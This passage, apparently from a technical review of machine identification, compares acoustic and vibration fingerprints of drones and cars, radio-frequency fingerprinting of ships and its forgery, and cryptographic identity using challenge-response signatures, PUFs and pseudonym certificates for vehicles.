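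The six Pandas were the hardest to tell apart. This is weak evidence that the classifier recognised more than the circumstances of each recording session, since those would not have made the Pandas especially hard to separate. It also means that the overall accuracy overstates how well the method separates cars of the same model. Each car drove its laps in a row, with a sensor that the researchers had aligned by eye, so the test doesn't show whether the method would recognise a car on another day. Baldini and colleagues left the effects of passengers, different drivers and worn tyres to later work.

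The method also needs the car's cooperation. A bystander cannot put a sensor on the dashboard of a passing car, and a remote service has to rely on the data the car sends. Someone who controlled the car could send a recording of another car's ride instead. Baldini and colleagues did not test such an attack. They intended the method for uses such as tolls and insurance, mainly where cryptography is unavailable or compromised, although it could also supplement cryptography.

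### Individual drones

Ramesh and colleagues first tested motors alone, running 54 of them, including 44 of one model, without propellers in a sound booth at about 6,000 revolutions per minute. Their system told ten motors of the same model apart with 91.8% accuracy. They then built 11 "drones", each a frame with four motors of that model, and accuracy rose to 99.5%. They attributed the improvement to the use of four motors per drone, since two drones are unlikely to have four pairs of similar motors.

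Ramesh and colleagues strengthened this test by recording on three days and always testing the system on a day it had not been trained on. They also left one, two or four of the drones out of training to see whether the system would report them as unseen. Overall accuracy was then 90.8%, but this figure combines the enrolled and left-out drones, so it does not measure how often an impostor would have passed.

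Real drones need propellers, whose noise might drown out the motors. Diao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Drone Authentication via Acoustic Fingerprint*, therefore recorded DJI Mini 2 drones hovering indoors, one metre and five metres from the microphones. They used eight drones, each with its own propellers and then with each of two spare sets, and treated the 24 combinations as separate drones. Their best classifier identified the right combination for 96.2% of one-second clips.

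They also ran ten open-set experiments. In each, they enrolled eight of the 24 combinations, used another eight as examples of unregistered drones during training, and kept the last eight out of training to serve as impostors. The same classifier correctly named the enrolled drones in 94.2% of clips on average, but recognised the impostors as unregistered in only 82.4%, accepting the other 17.6% as clips of enrolled drones. The sender of a parcel would face a lower risk, because the app checks for one particular drone, but a warehouse that admits any drone in its fleet would face the full risk.

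Zhang and colleagues moved the test outdoors and used ordinary phones. They recorded eight Mini 2 drones for three minutes a day on ten days and reported 99.6% accuracy in telling these enrolled drones apart. Their system can also report an unknown drone, but the 99.6% figure doesn't measure how likely it is to detect one.

| Study | Machines | Conditions | Source of the test data | Main result |
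|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidiropoulos and Papakostas | Cars from five makers | Microphone at the engine, bonnet open | Segments of the training recordings | 98.5% for the maker |
| Baldini and colleagues | 12 cars, six of one model | Motion sensor on the dashboard | Other laps from the same run | Over 90% |
| Ramesh and colleagues | 11 sets of four motors | Sound booth, no propellers | A different day | 99.5% |
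| Diao and colleagues | 24 combinations of eight bodies and ten propeller sets | Hovering indoors | 30% of each drone's audio | 96.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight drones | Hovering outdoors, recorded by phone | 15% of the audio from the same ten days | 99.6% |

### New propellers can make a new drone

Diao and colleagues concluded that a drone body with new propellers "can be regarded as a new drone". This supports uniqueness but counts against permanence. After a courier replaces drone 12's chipped propellers, it is still drone 12 to the courier and in any registry that lists it.

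In the first open-set experiment, Diao and colleagues enrolled the eight drones with their original propellers, then tested the same drones with one of two spare sets. The best classifier rejected 99.8% of the clips. However, its training examples of unregistered drones included the same bodies with the other spare set, so it had in effect learned to reject a familiar body with unfamiliar propellers. Without those examples, it might have accepted more of the clips.

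The other nine experiments also suggest that the propellers contribute much of the fingerprint. In those, some of the impostors had the same spare propellers as an enrolled drone, on a different body. Grouping the ten experiments by the number of such impostors gives a fairly clear pattern:

| Impostors sharing propellers with an enrolled drone (out of eight) | Number of experiments | Impostors' clips correctly rejected |
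|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.8% |
| Four | 3 | 88–91% |
| Five to seven | 6 | 66–85% |

The classifier was more likely to accept an impostor with an enrolled drone's propellers than one with an enrolled drone's body and different propellers. Something other than the propellers could explain this, such as similar recording conditions for drones that shared them. But if the pattern holds, a thief could improve their chances of passing off a drone as a courier's by fitting it with propellers the courier has thrown away.

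Zhang and colleagues also found that replacing parts significantly changes a drone's fingerprint, and said they were developing a re-registration procedure. Before re-enrolling a repaired drone, the courier would need another way to confirm that it is drone 12, because its sound can no longer identify it.

### Flying, carrying and ageing

Fingerprints also drift without any repairs. When Zhang and colleagues recorded an enrolled drone again after 40 hours of flight, it had no visible damage, but the error rate had grown from 0.4% to 3.5%. A delivery drone that flies four hours a day would reach 40 hours in ten days. In an experiment by Diao and colleagues, a screw hole wore out, which may have led the classifier to confuse two combinations that shared a body. They suggest that such changes could help to detect damage or tampering, but a system would need to distinguish tampering from ordinary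 wear.

The flying-drone tests also recorded only hovering. A drone turns or moves sideways by running some propellers faster than others, which changes its sound. *AIM* (2025), a study of tracking drones indoors by sound, found one main fundamental tone when a Mini 2 hovered or moved vertically, but two when it turned or moved horizontally. A customer can wait for the drone to hover, but a roadside sensor has to identify it however it is moving as it passes.

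The weight of a drone's package also matters. Zhang and colleagues recorded a drone with a 100-gram package and then with heavier ones, to test whether their system could detect a package swapped on the way. Its accuracy was 94.5% when the difference was 150 grams and 98% when it was 250 grams. This could be useful to the recipient, but it also means that a drone enrolled without a package may not match its own record when it arrives with one.

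Background noise reduced accuracy further. Zhang and colleagues mixed their recordings with sounds from a canteen, a city and a farm. When the drone was only slightly louder than the background, accuracy was above 87% in the canteen and the city but only about 71% on the farm, where birds and insects made sudden sounds. With a much quieter background, accuracy exceeded 93% in all three. Most of the phones they tried worked about equally well, but they had trained the system on recordings from every model they tested, so it may not work as well for a customer with a different phone.

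Distance may be the most serious practical limit. In the furthest test, the drone was only about 3.4 metres from the phone (2.4 metres above it and 2.4 metres to the side), a short range that Ling and colleagues criticise. Greater distances are difficult because, in Shulman's model of sound, sound pressure halves with each doubling of distance and air absorbs high frequencies more than low ones. The higher harmonics, which helped Zhang and colleagues distinguish their two Mini 2 drones, therefore fade first.

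### Replay and imitation

Zhang and colleagues ran a replay test in which a loudspeaker played one drone's sound while another drone hovered. The false match and false non-match rates were both 1.8%. Distortion from the loudspeaker and the sound of the impostor's own motors helped the system detect the fake.

How easily a microphone can pick up the impostor's own motors during a replay attack depends on where the loudspeaker is. Diao and colleagues did not test replay, but they describe an attacker who places the player close to the system's microphone, where the recording could be much louder than the drone overhead. A customer holding a phone would probably notice the player, but it might go unnoticed at an unattended docking station, where Ramesh and colleagues proposed to put the microphone.

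Ramesh and colleagues argue that acoustic fingerprints resist large-scale attacks because an attacker would have to alter the motors of each drone. This is an advantage over a digital certificate, which an attacker could steal and copy to many drones. But a parcel thief needs only one drone, and may not have to reproduce any defect exactly. The thief could buy 20 sets of propellers, record the drone with each, and use the set that sounds most like the courier's drone. Each extra set makes a false match more likely, as each extra record does in a search. None of these drone studies tested an attacker who chose or modified parts, so they provide little evidence of how well acoustic fingerprints would resist a determined imitator.

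### Little evidence on robots that walk or roll

Recent acoustic research has mostly pursued goals other than recognising individual machines. *AUDRON* (Chatterjee, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), for example, recognises types of drone. There is very little work from 2025 or 2026 on recognising individual ground robots by sound or movement, even though delivery robots and humanoids are among the machines people are most likely to meet at close range.

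The closest evidence comes from factories. *Systems and Methods for Authenticating Manufacturing Machines Through an Unobservable Fingerprinting System* (Koprov, Gadhwala and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on five robot arms, two milling machines and eight 3D printers. Each machine performed a fixed "password move" 30 times while an accelerometer recorded its vibrations. For the arms, the researchers left the sensor on the mounting platform and swapped the robots, so differences in how the sensor was attached could not explain the results. One method was trained only on the vibrations of the machine it had to recognise, as would be necessary if no other machine of that type were available. It rejected every recording from the other machines, but also about 7% of the recordings from the right one.

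These are good results for a small test, but they may not hold for robots on a pavement. A factory can attach a sensor to a machine and require the same movement every time, whereas a walking robot's vibrations also depend on the ground, its load and its route. Control software also determines much of a robot's gait. Every robot of the same model may share that software, and an update may change it. Koprov and colleagues did not test how the fingerprints change over months of use, but expected that machines might need to be enrolled again.

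Sound can also help to detect hostile control, which an identity check would miss. *WaveVerif* (Erdogan, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) used a phone to record a small desktop robot arm from up to a metre away. Its classifiers recognised which movement the arm was making with at least 80% accuracy under baseline conditions. The method could reveal that a hijacked robot is not carrying out its instructions, even if the robot's software reports that it is, but it does not identify the robot.

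Another option is to add a secret signal to a robot's movement instead of looking for natural differences. *Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel* (2026) presents a method in which a secret key determines small variations in the robot's actions, replacing random variations that its control software would have made anyway. Each symbol of a message has its own pattern. An observer who knows the key regenerates the possible patterns and reads each symbol by finding the one that best fits the movement. Because the signal comes from the key rather than the robot's body, the robot would keep it after a repair, but anyone who stole the key could use it in another robot. The observer also needs the secret key, so anyone able to check the signal could forge it too. Strangers in a street would therefore need a trusted service to check it for them.

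## Can a machine be recognised by its radio signal?

A radio signal carries traces of the transmitter that sent it, known as a radio fingerprint, which can reveal that a message with the right machine's number came from the wrong transmitter. Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, used these fingerprints to detect 89% of unknown vessels in the Istanbul Strait at least ten days after enrolment, with false alarms in about 5% of checks on enrolled vessels. However, Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Replicating the Signature*, forged the fingerprints of Bluetooth devices without access to the system they were deceiving. A matching fingerprint therefore doesn't prove that the right transmitter sent a message.

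### How a transmitter leaves its pattern

A digital radio sends data by varying a radio wave, called the carrier. Engineers describe the variation with two values, I and Q, which are the amplitudes of two copies of the carrier a quarter of a cycle apart. At any instant, the two values mark a point on a plane. Imperfections in real transmitters shift these points from the positions the data require.

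| Imperfection | Cause | Effect on the pattern of points |
|---|---|---|
| I/Q imbalance | The I and Q circuits have unequal gains, or the two copies of the carrier are not exactly a quarter of a cycle apart | Stretches or skews it |
| Carrier frequency offset | The oscillator that sets the carrier frequency runs slightly fast or slow | Rotates it steadily |
| Phase noise | The oscillator's timing varies randomly | Makes the rotation jitter |
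| Amplifier distortion | The amplifier boosts strong parts of the signal less than weak parts | Pulls the outer points inwards |

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels*, give equations for most of these effects. A simplified version, with phase noise added and the amplifier left out, is:

y(t) = [g<sub>I</sub> I(t) e<sup>jθ/2</sup> + j g<sub>Q</sub> Q(t) e<sup>−jθ/2</sup>] × e<sup>j(2πΔft + φ(t))</sup>

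Here I(t) and Q(t) are the intended components, g<sub>I</sub> and g<sub>Q</sub> are their gains, θ is the error in the angle between the two copies of the carrier, Δf is the carrier frequency offset and φ(t) is the phase noise. The symbol j is the square root of −1, and multiplying by e<sup>jα</sup> rotates a point by the angle α. In a perfect transmitter both gains are 1 and all the errors are zero, which leaves I(t) + jQ(t).

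Oscillator errors are small, up to ten parts per million in simulations by He and colleagues, or about 58 kHz for a Wi-Fi signal at 5.765 GHz. An ordinary receiver corrects these errors so that it can read the data, but a fingerprinting system uses them to identify the transmitter.

Specialists disagree about whether a fingerprint should include the carrier frequency offset. In their work, He and colleagues remove it because they consider oscillators too unstable for long-term identification. Abdul Razak and colleagues estimated 14 imperfections from ships' messages and found that only the offset separated the ships well, and that it barely changed over ten days. But it was a weak fingerprint by itself. Given messages from an enrolled ship and an unknown one, a test using only the offset rated the unknown ship as more suspicious 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network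 that analysed the signal itself reached 96%, so the fingerprint includes more than those 14 measurements.

### From a signal to a decision

Recognising a machine by its radio signal takes much the same steps as recognising a drone by its sound. A receiver records a message as a series of I and Q values, finds where the message begins and scales it to a standard power. The system may also correct the carrier frequency or convert the signal into a spectrum. A neural network, trained on messages from the enrolled transmitters, then reduces the result to a list of numbers, which the system compares with the enrolled fingerprints.

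The recording also depends on the signal's path. Walls, vehicles and the ground send echoes to the receiver, which strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. In a simulation with 12 Wi-Fi transmitters, He and colleagues trained neural networks with one pattern of echoes and tested them with another. Networks that used the raw signal lost more than 45% in accuracy, even with very little noise.

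He and colleagues largely solved this problem by dividing the signal at each frequency by the signal at a neighbouring one. Echoes affect neighbouring frequencies almost equally, so most of their effect cancels out. Accuracy then varied by no more than 1.6% between the echo patterns. But cancelling the echoes can remove part of the fingerprint. When Abdul Razak and colleagues tried a related method on ships, the chance of ranking an unknown ship as more suspicious than an enrolled one fell from 96% to 77%.

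### New receivers

A receiver's own oscillator, amplifier and I/Q imbalance add errors to every signal it records. The carrier frequency offset it measures is the difference between its own oscillator's frequency and the transmitter's. In He and colleagues' simulation, switching to a different receiver reduced accuracy by at least 25%.

To restore accuracy after a change of receiver, researchers sent the same test signal by cable from one high-quality transmitter to both the old receiver and the new one. They then trained a small neural network to convert the new receiver's recordings into what the old one would have recorded. Accuracy returned to more than 90% when the signal was about 250 times as strong as the noise. The method is attractive because the enrolled machines don't have to take part, but a simulated receiver has only the imperfections its designers thought to include.

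In *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) used recordings of real Wi-Fi transmitters to test whether a system could identify enrolled transmitters and reject others. They enrolled 37 of 114 transmitters at one receiver and moved the system to another, where it correctly identified the transmitter for 90.9% of signals from enrolled transmitters. At a threshold that accepted 90% of those signals, it also accepted 4.7% of signals from transmitters that were not enrolled.

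Two competing methods in the same test identified enrolled transmitters almost as accurately, at 89% and 90%, but wrongly accepted about 30% of the signals from unknown transmitters. Yao and colleagues suggest that training a system to ignore differences between receivers can make unknown transmitters look like enrolled ones.

The better method needed 20 labelled signals from every enrolled transmitter at the new receiver. A courier with 200 drones would have to collect 4,000 signals for each new roadside sensor. Each recording lasts only milliseconds, but every drone has to come within range of the sensor, and someone has to know which drone is transmitting.

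### Temperature and age

Zhang, Wang and colleagues list stability as one of four properties of a radio fingerprint, but they also list heat and ageing among the causes of a transmitter's distortions. Albousayri and Hamdaoui left each of their devices on for six minutes before recording it, so that the hardware could settle. When a robot goes from a warm shop into a cold street, its hardware may not have settled by the time it meets its first pedestrian.

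Over a few months, a radio's age may matter less than changes in its surroundings. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, recorded long-range LoRa radios in an office over five months. Three kinds of neural network kept their accuracy above 92% on recordings from different days. The conditions were easy, though, because every radio stood still two metres from the receiver. None of these studies followed transmitters for as many years as a car can stay in use.

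### A test on ships

Many ships broadcast their position, course and identity by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. Each ship identifies itself by a number, but AIS does not authenticate it, so anyone with a suitable radio can transmit under any ship's number.

Ships are useful for testing machine identification. A moving ship repeats its identity number every 2 to 10 seconds in the standard format of the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so a single receiver can collect thousands of labelled signals from many ships without their owners' help. New ships also keep arriving, which allows a realistic open-set test, where some of the signals come from ships the system has not enrolled. Abdul Razak and colleagues used one small USB receiver to record three periods over 13 days in September 2026. They enrolled 35 vessels in the first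 few days, then tested the system on 30 hours of traffic recorded at least ten days later, which included the same 35 vessels and 32 others. The only earlier open-set study of AIS they knew of had two unknown vessels.

Their system takes about ten milliseconds from the middle of each message, which leaves out the ship's number. A neural network turns this into a fingerprint of 512 values, and the system measures its distance from the ten closest enrolled fingerprints. It then calculates p, the share of genuine messages in a reference set that were even further away. A low p means that the message is unusual. The system keeps a running total for each stream of messages under the same number:

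new total = max(0, old total + ln(0.095 ÷ p))

A typical genuine message, with p = 0.5, lowers the total by 1.7, and an unusual one, with p = 0.01, raises it by 2.3. Because the total never falls below zero, a long run of ordinary messages can't offset suspicious ones that come later. The system raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. In the final test the threshold averaged about 37, which 17 messages in a row with p = 0.01 would be enough to reach.

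With thresholds chosen afterwards to give 5% false alarms, the system detected unknown vessels in 85% of 50-message runs when it added up evidence across messages, compared with 66% when it judged each message separately. Detection typically took about 16 messages, or between half a minute and three minutes.

### Strangers and insiders

The system can compare a ship's radio fingerprint with those of all enrolled ships or only with the fingerprint on file for the number the ship is using. The first comparison can reveal a ship that isn't enrolled, but not an enrolled ship using another ship's number, because its own fingerprint is also on file.

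| Ship and the number it uses | Detected by comparison with all enrolled vessels | Detected by comparison with the claimed vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown ship, number of a random enrolled vessel | 88.8% | 97.9% |
| Unknown ship, number of the enrolled vessel it most resembles | 88.8% | 58.0% |
| Enrolled ship, number of another at random | No better than chance | 98.4% |
| Enrolled ship, number of the one it most resembles | No better than chance | 93.5% |

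Each comparison raised false alarms in about 5% of runs. Abdul Razak and colleagues recommend using both, which could raise false alarms in up to about 10% of runs, but they did not test the two together. The "most resembles" cases are pessimistic because the researchers picked the closest match using their own data, which a real attacker would probably not have.

Most of the failures came from a few unknown vessels whose signals resembled those of enrolled ones. The system separated 27 of the 31 unknown vessels well from the enrolled ones, but for the worst two it did only slightly better than guessing. It also became less accurate as more vessels were enrolled. The chance that it ranked an unknown vessel as more suspicious than an enrolled one was 99.2% with ten enrolled vessels, 97.3% with 20 and 95.6% with 35.

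The network might have learned each ship's usual position and course instead of its radio's quirks, since the messages include position and course. Abdul Razak and colleagues checked this by training one network on a part of the message that contained them and another on an equally long part that didn't. The first was only slightly better at detecting unfamiliar radios, so message content probably contributed little. The labels are less certain because they came from the same unauthenticated numbers that an attacker could change.

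### Keeping up with drift

The running total also measures drift. If genuine messages still resembled the reference set, each would lower the total by 1.35 on average, before the limit at zero is applied. Half an hour after enrolment they lowered it by only about 0.87, and after ten days by 0.74. These two figures come from different groups of ships, but they suggest that most of the drift happens quickly, which points to changes in the signal's path or the ship's operating conditions more than to ageing.

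Because of this drift, a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate produced a rate of 20.9% after ten days. Abdul Razak and colleagues reset the threshold using the first quarter of the enrolled vessels' messages in the new period, which took less than five hours to arrive. They chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of these vessels' runs raised an alarm. On the remaining traffic the false alarm rate was 5.3%, although it ranged from 3.0% to 9.2% across five separately trained networks.

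This correction does not require examples of attacks, but the messages it uses must be genuine. If an attacker were already using an enrolled vessel's number, the system would treat the attacker's signals as normal drift and set the threshold too high. An operator could reduce this risk by using only messages from vessels that someone has identified by sight.

A false alarm rate of 5% per run is also hard to manage in practice. At a threshold close to the corrected one, enrolled vessels set off a false alarm about once every 433 messages on average, which is every 14 to 72 minutes for a moving ship. With 35 such ships in range, an operator would get at least one false alarm every couple of minutes. A stricter threshold with 1% false alarms per run would have detected only about 64% of unknown vessels, even if chosen with hindsight.

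### Robots and cars are harder

Combining weak evidence from many messages could work for any machine that transmits often under a fixed number. Among machines in public places, drones that broadcast their identity under Remote ID rules are most like ships in this respect. A delivery robot or driverless car may not broadcast a fixed number. Without one, it would be hard to tell which messages came from the same machine, and there would be no way to tell which machine's record to check.

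There is also less time to recognise a car than a ship, because a car passes a roadside sensor in seconds, while a ship can stay in range for many minutes. Someone sending a parcel by drone could wait longer, though three minutes is a long time to keep a drone hovering.

The ships' radios probably came from several manufacturers, whereas a courier's drones may all contain the same radio module. Albousayri and Hamdaoui's 31 Bluetooth devices were all the same kind of board, and some had very similar imperfections. The ship study also used a single receiver and antenna, whereas every customer's phone would be a new receiver. Phones generally don't give apps the raw radio signals that these methods need.

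### Forged fingerprints

The ship study tested only real transmitters that used the wrong number. Other researchers have tested attackers who shape the signal itself. In *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker improves a forgery using feedback from an accomplice's receiver. Ma and colleagues added small disturbances to genuine signals to make a system misidentify them. Albousayri and Hamdaoui estimated a device's imperfections from its transmissions and reproduced them in new messages.

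| Study | What the attacker needs | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, September 2025 | An accomplice's receiver with the same recognition system as the target's | Simulation with ten genuine transmitters | Mostly above 95% success, but 0.2% and 12.4% in two settings without a direct signal path |
| Ma and colleagues, December 2025 | Full knowledge of the recognition system | Disturbances added in software to recordings of ten LoRa radios | 98.9% of signals identified as the device the attacker chose |
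| Ma and colleagues, December 2025 | Radios of a similar type and a home-made recognition system | The same, with ten other LoRa radios as victims | 81.7% of signals misidentified |
| Albousayri and Hamdaoui, July 2026 | A software-controlled radio and recordings of the target device | Forged signals fed directly to the recognition system | More than 97% success with 12 enrolled devices, 40–50% with 31 |

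The high success rate in the September 2025 study is weak evidence about real radios. The simulated transmitters differed only in their I/Q imbalance, so the attacker had to imitate just one kind of imperfection. When Albousayri and Hamdaoui tried the same method on their Bluetooth devices, it worked very well if the attacker had full access to the target's receiver and recognition system, but failed without that access.

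Ma and colleagues' figure of 81.7% is how often their attack made the system misidentify a transmitter. The attack could make a courier's system mistake drone 12 for another drone, but the attacker couldn't choose which, so the figure doesn't measure how often an attacker could impersonate a particular drone. The weakness is still serious, because random noise of the same strength caused almost no errors. However, Ma and colleagues added the disturbances to signals that the system had already processed, rather than transmitting them by radio.

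The July 2026 attack is the most realistic of the three because Albousayri and Hamdaoui also transmitted their forgeries to the target's receiver, from up to seven metres away. The attack succeeded less often as the signal weakened, but after they compensated for their own radio's imperfections, it worked almost as often as when they fed signals directly to the system. The forged messages remained readable and could contain anything the attacker wanted. An older method that only added disturbances succeeded about 63% of the time with full access, but corrupted nearly 15% of the bits.

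The forgeries failed more often with 31 devices because more of the enrolled devices resembled one another, so the lower success rate doesn't mean that larger systems are safer. This was a closed-set test, so an attacker who only wanted to pass as some enrolled device would always have succeeded. An open-set system might have stopped some of the forgeries, but Albousayri and Hamdaoui didn't test one.

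Only Albousayri and Hamdaoui, in the July 2026 study, compared possible defences. They tried five ways of representing the signal before recognition. The attack was least successful against the system that used the phase derivative, which is how fast the signal's phase changes from one sample to the next. That system was also the most accurate with genuine devices. But the attackers had refined their forgeries against a system that used raw signals, and an attacker who expected the phase derivative might do better. Xu and colleagues only suggested defences, such as training the system on forged signals, and Ma and colleagues left defences to future work.

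### Are radio fingerprints unforgeable?

Researchers often present radio fingerprints as very hard or impossible to forge. Abdul Razak and colleagues conclude that "AIS identities can be forged freely, but the transmitter behind them cannot." Yet they cite the two impersonation studies and acknowledge that they did not test forged fingerprints.

Forgery is likely to be difficult. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that a forger has to measure the target's signal, construct an imitation and send it through an imperfect radio and an unfamiliar path. Each step adds errors, and the forger has to succeed repeatedly. They therefore argue that any claim of unforgeability should specify the attacker's abilities. Albousayri and Hamdaoui have now shown that an attacker with one suitable radio can overcome these difficulties, at least at short range and against a system that can't reject unknown devices.

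Radio fingerprints can therefore be forged, but they can often expose someone who copies a machine's number and transmits with an ordinary radio. That would hinder many parcel thieves, though not one with the right equipment and skills.

A radio fingerprint's underlying weakness is that it isn't secret. A machine reveals it with every message, and its owner can't easily replace it after someone has copied it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest adding a fresh challenge, which would stop an attacker from simply replaying old messages but would not by itself stop Albousayri and Hamdaoui's method, which can put a forged fingerprint on any message, including the answer to a challenge.

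Checking a long stream of messages might work better. If a forgery has the same small error in every message, the evidence against it could add up, as it did for the unknown ships. A more accurate forgery would leave little evidence to add up. None of these studies tested a forged fingerprint against a system that checks many messages.

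## Can a machine prove its identity with a cryptographic key?

A machine can prove that it holds a particular private key, and this proof is much stronger than a match between two recordings. Wind and worn propellers don't affect it, and an impostor without the key has practically no chance of passing. Baldini and colleagues, who recognised cars by their ride, still consider cryptography the primary solution in most cases. But a key is data, so anyone who copies it can impersonate the machine.

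### A challenge and a response

Suppose the courier in the parcel example has given each drone its own key pair and certificate. When a drone arrives, the sender's phone could check it in five steps:

1. The phone sends a challenge, which is a new random number, typically 128 bits long.
2. The drone uses its private key to sign a message containing the challenge and the order number. It returns the signature with its certificate.
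3. The phone checks who signed the certificate. In this case the courier did, and a body that the phone already trusts signed the courier's own certificate. Following the signatures up to a trusted body is called chain validation.
4. The phone checks that the certificate is in date and covers deliveries, and that the courier has not revoked it (cancelled it early, perhaps because someone stole the drone).
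5. The phone uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature on the message.

The challenge has to be hard to predict. If it had only four digits, an attacker who had recorded the real drone's answers to 1,000 different challenges could answer the next one about one time in ten. With a 128-bit challenge, a billion recorded answers would give the attacker a chance of about 3 in 10<sup>30</sup>.

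Schnorr signatures, one common type, show how a drone can use a secret without revealing it. They rely on an elliptic curve, a set of points that a computer can add together. Everyone uses the same starting point, G. The private key is a whole number a, and the public key is the point A = aG, which means G added to itself a times. A computer can quickly calculate A from a, but there is no publicly known practical way for an ordinary computer to work back from A to a. To sign a message m, the drone picks a new secret random number r and calculates:

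R = rG

c = H(R, A, m)

s = r + ca

H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short number that changes unpredictably with any change to the data. The signature consists of R and s. The phone calculates c for itself and accepts the signature if sG = R + cA. A genuine signature passes because sG = (r + ca)G = rG + c(aG) = R + cA. The random number r hides the private key within s. If the drone used the same r for two messages, anyone could subtract one s from the other and solve for a, so a poor random number generator can reveal the key.

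This check has no similarity threshold, so there is no trade-off between false matches and false non-matches. Enrolling another 10,000 drones doesn't make a false match noticeably more likely either. How well it works against an attacker depends on the deception:

| Deception | Does a challenge and response stop it? |
|---|---|
| Copied identifier | Yes. The impostor can copy the number and the certificate, but not the private key. |
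| Replay | Yes, if every challenge is new and unpredictable. |
| Imitated trait | Yes. The phone doesn't measure any traits. |
| Sybil attack | Only if the issuer limits how many identities each party can get. |
| Relay attack | No. The real drone supplies the right answer from elsewhere. |
| Hostile control | No. The hijacked drone still has its key. |

The revocation check works only if the phone's list of revoked certificates is up to date. If a thief takes a drone at noon and the phone last downloaded the list that morning, the drone will pass. Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, point out that devices could avoid such lists by fetching new certificates frequently, but that most cars can't connect often enough. Drones that return to base after each delivery could connect often enough, so the courier could issue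 each drone a certificate every morning, set it to expire that night, and stop issuing certificates to a stolen drone.

### Where to keep the key

The simplest place to store a key is the machine's ordinary memory, but software with enough access can copy it from there. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 that stored a key with "world-readable permissions", which let any program on the robot read it. That key controlled access to the robot, but an identity key stored the same way would be just as easy to copy.

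A secure chip generates the private key and computes signatures internally, and has no command for exporting the key. An intruder in the drone's software can still use the chip to sign messages, but only until the courier regains control, because the intruder can't take the key. A thief can still move the chip to another drone.

A protected key is hard to copy, but its owner may still be able to create many identities. Drake makes this distinction in *Agent Identity Registry System* (2026), an individual proposal for naming robots and software agents. No standards body has adopted the proposal. Some hardware can protect any number of keys, so one owner could use it to create thousands of identities. To prevent this, Drake would allow only one identity per chip and require the chip's manufacturer to vouch for it as a particular physical unit. Someone who wanted to pose as many machines, known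 as a Sybil attack, would then have to buy a chip for each one.

Another option is a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose manufacturing variations yield a secret. It uses the same kind of chance differences as a radio fingerprint, but keeps them inside the chip. One common kind of PUF uses memory cells. Each cell has two nearly identical halves, and small differences between them usually make the cell start with the same value, 0 or 1, every time the power comes on. The pattern of starting values differs from chip to chip, so the chip can derive its key from the pattern when needed instead of storing it while the power is off.

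The pattern is slightly noisy because heat and ageing can change a cell's starting value. A single wrong bit makes a key useless. If each cell had a 5% chance of starting with the wrong value, a 128-bit key read directly from 128 cells would be correct only about 0.14% of the time.

Error correction solves this problem by using several cells for each bit. In a simple version, the chip picks a random secret bit at enrolment and repeats it 15 times to make a codeword, c. It then reads the starting values of 15 cells, w, and stores

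h = w ⊕ c

where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. The stored value h is called helper data. Later, the chip reads the cells again and gets w′, which may contain errors. It calculates

w′ ⊕ h = c ⊕ (w ⊕ w′)

The machine recovers the original codeword, with an error wherever a cell has changed. A majority vote among the 15 cells for each secret bit gives the correct bit as long as no more than seven are wrong. A 128-bit key takes 1,920 cells, and if errors are independent, it comes out wrong only about once in 43,000 attempts. With five cells per bit, it would be wrong about 14% of the time. Real designs use more efficient codes.

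The helper data can be public as long as cells start as 0 and 1 equally often. If 60% of cells started as 1, an attacker who saw the helper data could guess each secret bit correctly about 79% of the time, and the key would be much weaker than a random key of the same length.

### Certificates that hide which car is speaking

The most developed plans for machine certificates in public places are for cars. In the US design that Brecht and colleagues describe, each car broadcasts its position, speed and recent path up to ten times a second, so that nearby cars can warn their drivers of a likely collision. The car signs these messages, but receivers don't send it a challenge first, because it broadcasts to everyone in range. Instead, each message includes the time and position, so a receiver can reject one that is old or comes from the wrong place.

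If a car used one certificate for all its messages, anyone with enough roadside receivers could track its owner for years. The design therefore uses pseudonym certificates, which show that the sender is an approved vehicle but contain no real-world identifier. A car might switch to a different one every five minutes.

Changing certificates gives a car limited privacy, because someone who recorded every message could still follow the car through a change by the continuous path of its reported positions. The designers wanted to make it hard to tell whether messages recorded in two distant places came from the same car.

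An early trial gave each car a different certificate for every five-minute period, or 105,120 a year. Americans drive for less than an hour a day on average, so more than 95% of these would have gone unused. Brecht and colleagues recommend at least 20 certificates a week, all valid for the whole week, or at least 1,040 a year. With 20 certificates, a car that drove for seven hours a week and switched every five minutes would use each one about four times. An eavesdropper could link the uses of the same certificate, but only within that week.

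Having 20 certificates valid at once also lets one car pose as 20. An attacker who controlled a car, or had copied its keys, could use all its certificates together to report 20 stationary cars on an empty motorway. Every signature would be valid, and the certificates are designed not to show that they belong to the same car. This attack would not have worked in the trial's design, because only one certificate was valid at a time.

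Brecht and colleagues assume that the messages only trigger warnings and do not control the car. The main risk they identify is that drivers will switch the system off after too many false warnings. The danger would be greater if a driverless car braked in response to them.

A radio fingerprint could expose the attack, since all 20 supposed cars would use the same transmitter. But it could also let an eavesdropper recognise a legitimate car after it switched certificates. Brecht and colleagues acknowledge this privacy threat but do not address it in their design.

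### Protecting drivers from the certificate issuers

Pseudonyms would offer little protection if the organisation issuing them could look up whose they were, so the US design divides the job of issuing them between organisations. A registration authority receives each car's request and passes it to a certificate authority.

The car doesn't have to send thousands of public keys. It sends one, A = aG, and a rule f that produces a different number for each certificate. For certificate i, the registration authority calculates a new public key:

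B<sub>i</sub> = A + f(i)G

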